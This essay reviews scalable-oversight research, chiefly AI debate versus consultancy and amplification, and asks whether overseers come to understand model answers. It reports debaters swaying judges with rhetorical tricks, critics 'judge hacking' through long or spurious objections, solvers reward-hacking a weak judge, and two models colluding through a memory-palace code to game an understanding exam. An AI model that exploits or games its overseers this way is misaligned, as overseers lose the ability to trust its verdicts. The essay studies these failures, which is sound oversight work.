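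The overseer could let the model split up the task. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that people's ability to split up tasks doesn't scale well to complex ones, and cites evidence that models can learn to do it. But then she has to judge whether the model has asked the right questions. If it splits the audit into "Are the sums right?" and "Are the dates right?", both answers may be yes even though the accounts are wrong.

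### What amplification and debate ask of a person

Amplification requires more skill from the person than debate does. She has to find useful questions and decide how to combine the answers, and the model learns from how she does this, including from her value judgements. In a debate, the models choose which part of the question to argue about, and she only has to settle the point they dispute.

The helpers' incentives also differ from those in debate. Christiano and colleagues point out that in amplification an independent copy answers each smaller question, while in debate the answer comes from a model that is trying to win. If training has worked, the copy has no reason to mislead the manager. But it also gains nothing by finding another copy's mistake, so she has to arrange the checks herself. Shah and colleagues base their hopes mainly on debate because of theoretical results about it.

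The manager also learns different things from each method. If the accounts are right, a debate shows her one correct entry, while amplification gives her ten subtotals that make up the whole income. The subtotals would help her explain to the board which months brought in the money. If the accounts are wrong, the debate leads her to entry 612, while amplification may give her a corrected total without any sign that it was changed.

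## Do judges decide more accurately after hearing a debate?

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In most experiments since then, researchers choose questions they know the answers to and count how often a judge picks the right answer after a debate. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for one answer. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would do no better than chance.

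### Stories the judge hasn't read

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave human judges hard reading-comprehension questions, along with a debate of one or two turns about each answer. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), these short debates did not improve the judges' accuracy.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid a story from the judge. The debaters had read it and could quote from it, and the judge knew that the quotations were genuine. Michael explains in his talk that the stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and that a judge who hasn't read the story stands in for a non-expert. Judges decided more accurately after debate than after consultancy when skilled people were debating, but not when GPT-4 was. Many of the errors in consultancies occurred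 because the judge never saw an important piece of evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same design with stronger models as debaters. Human judges gave 953 verdicts and were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 14 of the consultancies, the judge accepted a wrong answer although the consultant had offered no plausible evidence for it. Most of the wrong verdicts in debates occurred because the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

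These judges couldn't see the story, so every quotation was new to them, and debate could help simply by supplying the relevant passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too. The manager is partly in the position of these judges. She can open the ledger but has no time to read 1,000 entries, so a debater who quotes entry 612 saves her from having to search for it. But the quotation doesn't help her see why a deposit isn't income. An overseer of more capable models will often have all the evidence in front of her without being able to assess it.

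In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. Many of the tasks, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, had no information hidden from the judges. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and judges who heard a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone.

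Beating consultancy is also a fairly easy test for debate to pass. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, say it only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half of the time. They also think judges' accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be very accurate without providing any oversight.

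Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much a model gains by arguing for the truth:

score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that she gives the false answer after a model has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, and a model is more likely to convince the judge by arguing for the true answer. In a small experiment with 100 mathematics questions, debate scored highest of the methods tested. Consultancy scored lower than a judge who heard no arguments, perhaps because the exchange with the judge gave the consultant more chances to mislead her.

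### Judges who already have an opinion

An overseer often has some opinion before a model says anything, whereas few people have views about a story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They gave an initial answer, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again.

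Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. The difference came mostly from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant for them.

The consultancy results give a rough idea of how much easier it is to argue for the truth. When a GPT-4o consultant disagreed with a judge's initial answer, judges who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 75% of the time, while those who had started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time.

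Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people have weaker opinions about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. One pair is about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it paid for research into them and then decided they weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of about 100 words for each side.

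There were 507 participants across five experiments, and each judged only one pair, so what someone learned from one debate couldn't affect another verdict. They chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The percentages for the two main groups correspond to these numbers of people:

| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
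|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small decline after consultancy was not. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy did not improve. After debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

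Debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong (35%), while consultancy corrected 16 of 39 (41%). But debate misled only 4 of the 38 who started out right, and consultancy misled 18 of 41. Rahman and colleagues' results have the same pattern, so in both studies debate helped mainly by misleading fewer people who were already right. How much this would help an overseer depends on how often a single adviser would be wrong. The researchers set that at half, and a model that is usually right would mislead far fewer people.

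The debate group's final accuracy is less impressive than its improvement, because the group happened to start well below 50%. Someone guessing 92 times would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time, so the group's final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. With so few people, the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also easily be chance.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read the debate about US policy in the 1970s might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Learning from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should make this easier. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 49% to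 67%, so that accuracy is not distinguishable from chance.

Carro and colleagues nevertheless say that the benefit of debate appears to transfer to related questions, because people were about as accurate on the related question as the other group was on the question actually debated. But accuracy on the related question could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher than on the debated one, a range that includes no transfer at all. The experiment is a good idea, but it would need many more people to support their claim.

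An overseer may be able to use her own confidence to decide which of her verdicts to trust. Carro and colleagues pooled people who had judged the debated question alone with those who went on to discuss it in a group, and found that 61.3% of the verdicts after debate were right. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right, but these made up only 28% of the total. The manager could act on the verdicts she feels sure of and send the rest, which would be most of them, to an accountant.

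### Does rhetoric help the wrong side?

Debaters in these studies argued in whatever style came naturally to the model. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side deliberately uses rhetorical tricks. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had models argue over whether the culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty. The models could interpret the evidence in different ways but could not invent any. For each story, the researchers produced an ordinary debate and 16 others in which one side used one of four techniques:

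- anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first
- logical fallacies, such as attacking a position the opponent doesn't hold
- jargon that makes an argument sound more expert without adding to it
- wordiness

Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a $0.50 bonus by naming the real culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness, but none was statistically significant. The study therefore supports the claim that such techniques work on average, but it doesn't show which ones do. The wordy debaters also gave an extra supporting reason, so part of their advantage may have come from that reason.

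Liu and colleagues screened the debates before showing them to anyone. Six models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The effect of telling a model to use jargon and accepting its first output is therefore probably smaller than 8.6 points. But training would also select arguments that sway a judge, and far more thoroughly, so the screened debates may be the more relevant test for oversight.

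Only 88 participants correctly identified which side had used a technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have protected them. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people who had already rejected an argument may have been more likely to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the order was fixed for each story. The two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks *second*.

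### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Liu and colleagues told their models to use these techniques, but models might learn similar ones if training rewards them for winning. Training changes the debaters but usually not the judge. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, a debater can learn to win by exploiting it instead of by being right. Researchers call this judge hacking.

For several years it was unclear whether training debaters helped. An attempt in 2023 produced no significant gain in accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, again using stories. In both studies, the researchers told the models which answer to defend.

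Two studies in 2026 trained models to solve mathematics problems while a critic argued against each solution and a weaker model acted as judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the solver's answers in the study by Wells and colleagues became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, which already solved most of them before training.

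Kenton and colleagues used harder problems of their own. One Gemini model played both the solver and the critic, and a smaller one judged:

1. The solver writes a solution.
2. The critic writes a short argument that the solution is wrong.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

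The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement. When they trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

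The gain in peak accuracy was modest, from 72.6% without a critic to 74.7% with one. A solver trained on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more, and they seem right, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The judge could solve only 67% of the problems by itself, so here a weaker model did help train a stronger one.

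This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. When the critic nearly always wins, the solver gets roughly the same reward for right and wrong answers, so it can't learn from the reward. Kenton and colleagues say that hacking the judge is probably the default result of training with debate unless developers restrict the players.

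A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem for these mathematics questions, but it prevented the critic from making some objections clearly. An auditor could explain the deposit in entry 612 within 150 words, but explaining a flaw in a long safety argument might take many more. A length limit also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses, and would do nothing about jargon, for example.

An extra round of debate may help too. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. They also cite work by Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by generating several answers and keeping the one that did best with the judge. In that work, adding rounds of criticism improved accuracy, while improving the critic in the same way added little.

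### Would a jury be harder to fool?

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win. They suggest that a diverse jury might reduce this risk, because a trick that works on one judge may not work on the others.

To test this with people, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their judges into groups of three who had read the same debate but hadn't necessarily met, and counted the majority's verdict as the group's. The share of groups with the right verdict rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The same judges improved by about 13 percentage points when counted individually, compared with 19 for the groups.

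A majority vote is more likely than a single judge to give the answer most people favor, whether or not it is correct. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. A jury protects against errors that a few people make, but it is easier to fool than a single judge on questions that most people get wrong. A debater trained against a jury would have a reason to look for those questions. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, so they measured how juries do on average, not how they do against a debater who looks for questions that most people get wrong.

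Juries of models have gained even less. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. The extra judges added little because the best models in the test made most of the same mistakes.

Discussion among judges doesn't reliably help either. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who had read a debate were about as accurate after discussing it in a group (62.2%) as before (63.0%). Panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to agree, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, a lone dissenter abandoned a right answer 26% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18% of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved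 after discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave these judges different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped.

### When debate has helped

Model judges are much cheaper than people, but the results for them are mixed. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so the debaters had little to tell them. When the researchers told judges to start from a true or a false belief about the topic, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no real difference to the other larger models.

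Judges can also choose the wrong answer because their own reasoning is faulty. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read the transcripts of 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge hadn't used that criticism.

Elasky and colleagues offer the clearest account of when debate helps a model judge. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out the rule that changes one grid into another. Nothing was hidden from the judge. One model proposed an answer, and a critic said whether it agreed, so neither had to defend something it thought was false. The researchers averaged the judge's accuracy on right answers with its accuracy on wrong answers, so it couldn't do well by approving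 everything. They also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
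| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the last two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points instead of 14. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues say these judges summarised the critic's objection as testimony instead of verifying it.

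This explanation is plausible but needs more testing, because the experiment included only five pairs. The two conditions held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. In a later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues add mathematics problems and say that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

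Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found no significant effect from the number of turns, but they suggest their problems may have been too simple. In theory, debate is most powerful when it narrows a very long argument to one step, as in the ten halvings of the ledger. Short problems don't need that narrowing, and they leave little room for obfuscated arguments.

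Debate has helped most when the debaters could give the judge facts she didn't have, or when the critic was better at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections. Developers who train debaters also have to stop them from winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The manager would probably benefit from a challenger that tells her entry 612 is a deposit, if she then checks the invoice and asks whether the company would have to return the money. She would probably do no better than she would alone if she only noted that the two models disagree and sided with the one that sounds more like an accountant.

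## Do overseers come away understanding the answer?

A judge can choose the right answer after a debate without understanding it. If the manager's verdicts on ledgers improve from 60% right to 80%, she may have learned some accounting or only got better at telling which model to believe. Carro and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with a second question on the same topic, but too few people answered it to settle the matter.

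### Four questions for the manager

An examiner could find out more by turning the abilities on Hills's list into questions. Suppose the model has explained what is wrong with entry 612. The manager closes the conversation, so that she can't get its help, and answers these:

1. Why is entry 612 wrong?
2. What if the goods had reached the customer on the last day of the year? What if the deposit had been £38,417?
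3. A customer pays £1,200 on 1 October for a year's subscription, and the company's year ends on 31 December. How much of the payment is income this year?
4. Here are 20 entries from another ledger. Which of them are wrong?

Asking the manager for an explanation is the weakest test, because she can repeat the model's words, and whoever marks her answer may be swayed by how well she writes. The "what if" questions are harder to answer from memory, because she has to know which facts about the entry matter. The £40,000 would have been income if the company had delivered before the end of the year, but a different sum would have changed nothing. For the subscription, she has to see that the company has earned three months out of twelve, so £300 is income and £900 is still a debt. The 20 entries should include some advance payments that the clerk recorded correctly, and perhaps an order that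 the company delivered in November but still lists as a debt. A manager who had only learned to be suspicious of advance payments would flag the correct entries and miss the November order.

The overseer would have to answer similar questions before hearing from the model, in case she already knew the accounting. The exam also can't be too short, because someone who guesses on ten yes-or-no questions gets at least eight right about one time in 18.

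### Rewarding the model for her exam results

Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017 that developers could train a model to give people understanding by rewarding it when those people pass an exam. His post, *True understanding comes from passing exams*, starts from the problem that a model's true answer can still be useless or harmful. A model might truthfully report that a strategy will reduce cancer without mentioning that the strategy works by killing everyone. Or it might report a relationship between proteins that even an expert couldn't follow.

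His exam has two models and one person:

1. Both models start with the same beliefs about a subject. The developers draw up an enormous set of yes-or-no questions that, on those beliefs, are close to 50–50.
2. The first model receives new evidence and explains to the person what it has learned.
3. A random draw picks one question. The second model, which has seen neither the evidence nor the conversation, puts the question into words the person can understand.
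4. The person answers, and both models earn a reward if she is right.

The person answers only one of the billion exam questions, since nobody could answer them all. The question isn't revealed to the first model in advance, so the model has to prepare her for all of them. The set includes the negation of every question, so someone who always says no is right only half the time. Armstrong would hold the exam occasionally and without warning, which leaves the person free to use what she has learned the rest of the time.

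If the list of questions is short, the model could have the manager memorise the answers. Armstrong relies mainly on the size of the set to prevent this, but size alone isn't enough. A ledger with 1,000 entries provides 499,500 questions of the form "Are entries 14 and 380 both right?", and the manager can answer all of them by remembering that only entry 612 is wrong. Testing whether she understands the accounting requires questions about entries that aren't in the ledger.

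A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a subtler way to cheat. The first model gets the person to memorise a code as a series of objects in an imaginary building (a memory palace). The second model then translates a question about proteins into something like "Is the third object a warm colour?" The person gives the right answer without learning anything about proteins. Armstrong agreed this could work but thought it was brittle, because both models would have to use exactly the same code and developers might be able to disrupt that.

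A more ordinary kind of teaching to the test seems more worrying. The exam can only include questions that someone has defined formally. If the developers have a definition of having cancer but none of being alive, the exam can't test whether the patients survive, and the model gains nothing by mentioning it. Someone also has to know the right answers. If the marks depend on what the first model believes, it can earn a better score by persuading the listener of its beliefs, including the false ones.

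### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of what it had learned to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing many possible continuations. To find something to teach, the researchers searched its internal activations for patterns, which they called concepts, that consistently separated the continuation it preferred from ones it rejected. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples, and that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did. Fewer than 2% of the candidates remained.

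One puzzle shows what such a concept can look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, let a black pawn drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn hadn't advanced, White would be lost.

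Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided. Then they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles that used the same concepts, and a move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
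| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

This teaching used no words, not even names for the concepts, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't always clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common. The grandmasters practised on a position, saw how a stronger player would continue, and worked out the rest. This is testimony only in the broad sense that includes showing, and it fits Hills's view that this kind of ability comes from practice. But no group in the study received explanations in words, so we can't conclude that explanations would have worked less well.

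The scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because if each concept counts once, this mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests, and its authors call the study a proof of concept.

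What the grandmasters learned is also uncertain. They may only have become more willing to look for strange moves. The researchers could rule this out for the weaker version of AlphaZero, because it improved more after training on a concept's puzzles than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters. And because they scored the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's, a grandmaster could score well either by understanding the position or by learning AlphaZero's style.

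A "what if" question would help separate these. Someone who understands the queen sacrifice can say that it fails if the pawn stays on its starting square. The researchers did ask the grandmasters to write down their thoughts, and one explained what a quiet queen move prevented, what it protected and which later pawn advance it prepared. That sounds like understanding, at least of that position, but nobody scored the comments.

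The manager is in a much weaker position than these pupils. The researchers suspected that only experts at the limits of human knowledge could learn such concepts, so they chose people who had spent their lives on chess. The manager is also trying to understand one particular verdict, and can't swap it for whichever of the model's ideas is easiest to teach.

### Reading an answer or searching for one

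Most overseers will get their explanations in ordinary language. Studies that compare chatbots with search engines give some idea of how much people learn that way, although the participants were learning about a topic and weren't supervising anything.

The largest of these, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants. According to Melumad's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, participants in most of the experiments researched a practical topic, such as growing vegetables, using either a chatbot or ordinary Google results. They could take as long as they liked, and then they wrote advice for a friend.

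The chatbot users wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. When 1,501 other people rated advice without knowing how the writer had researched it, they found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025). The difference remained when both groups saw the same facts, so extra information in the search results doesn't fully explain it. Melumad thinks the searchers learned more because they had to read, interpret and combine the sources themselves.

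That explanation is plausible, but the advice people write reflects their effort as well as their knowledge. The chatbot users put less effort into writing, and some may have understood more than they wrote. Someone who had to answer the four questions about the ledger would be less likely to leave out what she knew.

A smaller study, *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), found no such difference. In it, 194 people used a chatbot or a search engine to research a familiar controversy, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They listed arguments on both sides before and after. The chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average and the searchers 2.58. Their written reasons for their own opinions scored 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4, respectively. The chatbot users gained no more even though they spent about eight minutes on the task, compared with five and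 a half for the searchers.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in new arguments runs from roughly 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to 0.8 more, so the data are consistent with a modest effect in either direction. Most people have already heard the main arguments about school uniforms, so participants may have had little left to learn. An overseer facing an unfamiliar kind of accounting or safety research would have more to learn.

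Memory tests don't settle the question either. In *Learning and Engaging With AI* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2026), 60 people wrote short answers to 12 questions, such as what threatens sea turtles, using either the web or a chatbot whose answers they could check online. On a surprise test about half an hour later, the two groups remembered about equally well. But the test measured recall of single facts, such as one human activity that harms turtles. A person can remember that fishing nets kill turtles without being able to say whether a new kind of net would be safer.

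Students who use language models over a whole course seem to do better. *The calculator analogy* reports that four meta-analyses published in 2025 found generally positive effects on knowledge and achievement. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 randomised trials of personalised learning aids, with 955 participants in total. The aids raised knowledge by about half a standard deviation, but the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find a large benefit or a large harm, and the review rates the evidence as very low certainty. A learning aid that sets exercises and corrects mistakes is also very different from an audit report that includes an explanation.

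### When understanding is only a feeling

Overseers usually judge for themselves whether they have understood an answer, and they can be wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who questioned a single consultant became much more confident without becoming more accurate. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

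Chatbots don't always have this effect, though. Melumad and Yun's chatbot users felt they had learned less than the searchers did, and in Yu and colleagues' study the two groups rated their own learning almost identically. People's impressions may be fairly accurate when they know they have only read a summary. The risk is probably greater when a model gives reasons for a verdict, because following each sentence feels much like seeing why the verdict is right.

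In Si and colleagues' 2024 fact-checking experiment, people tended to accept explanations that were convincing but wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then, so wrong explanations should be rarer on such questions. But the problem persisted in Shi and colleagues' 2026 test, where raters did worse with a model's help on the questions the model got wrong.

Someone who understands why deposits are debts should be able to reject a fluent argument that they are income. An examiner could therefore give the manager a sound explanation of one entry and an unsound one of another, without saying which is which. If she finds both equally clear, she hasn't understood either well enough to rely on her own judgement.

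### Which work the learner has to do

The chess players attempted every puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's solution. Melumad and Yun's searchers had to put together an account from several sources. In Marois and colleagues' study, people who checked the chatbot's answers and engaged more with it tended to remember more, although they may have been more interested to begin with. These results suggest that people learn more when they do some of the thinking themselves, and that the source of the facts may matter less.

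Marois and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Ju, who had people read an article, summarise it and answer questions from memory. Those who had an AI's help writing the summary gave 25.1% fewer correct answers than those who worked alone, and those who only had an AI guide their reading gave 12% fewer, though both groups generally finished sooner.

People may gain only a shallow understanding of an answer even when they have the opportunity to look into it further. Melumad and Yun gave people a chatbot that showed web links next to its summaries. These people gained shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary Google results, because having a summary made them less motivated to open the links. A manager who receives an explanation together with the invoice for entry 612 may well not open the invoice.

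More effort doesn't always help, either. In *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), people studied from books, the web or a GPT chatbot. The book group struggled to score well at first, perhaps because looking things up by hand took much of their limited time, but they may have retained more two weeks later. Prior knowledge probably matters too. *Reimagining plant science training in the era of generative artificial intelligence* cites a study in which students who started out knowing less about a topic also learned less when they used language models. Boyd would expect this, since those students had less to connect the explanations to.

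Rather than audit 1,000 entries, the manager could judge ten herself, compare her answers with the model's, and then try ten new ones, much as the grandmasters did with their puzzles, all in her afternoon. That might be enough for advance payments, where one idea covers many cases, but not for a subject with dozens of unfamiliar ideas. She would also need some other reason to believe that the model's first ten answers were right.

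### A trial that would score both

Among the best-known trials of debate and amplification, Carro and colleagues' second question is about as close as any comes to measuring understanding. A better trial could use problems whose answers experts know and the participants don't, such as those that Recchia and colleagues published with notes on every error. It would assign people at random to one of five conditions, all with the same amount of time:

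- the problem alone
- a model's verdict
- the verdict with an explanation
- a debate
- an answer built up from smaller questions, which people can ask the model to open up

Some of the model's verdicts would have to be wrong. Participants would give their own verdicts, then answer the four kinds of question from the ledger exam without access to the model. Two weeks later, they would answer new questions. They would also predict their marks before seeing them, which would show whether they only felt they understood. A test of background knowledge at the start would show who gains from which method.

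The trial would have to be large. Suppose people who read an explanation judge 60% of new cases correctly, and debate raises this to 70%. If each person judges one case, the researchers would need about 350 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each person judge several cases would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because someone who gets one case right is more likely to get the others right.

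Debate might improve people's verdicts without improving their answers about new cases. The manager could then use it to decide whether to sign the accounts, but she would still need an accountant to write the rule for the clerks. If reading an explanation raised the marks people expected to get more than the marks they got, she would be better off with only the model's verdict and its test record, which wouldn't leave her thinking that she could judge the next ledger herself.
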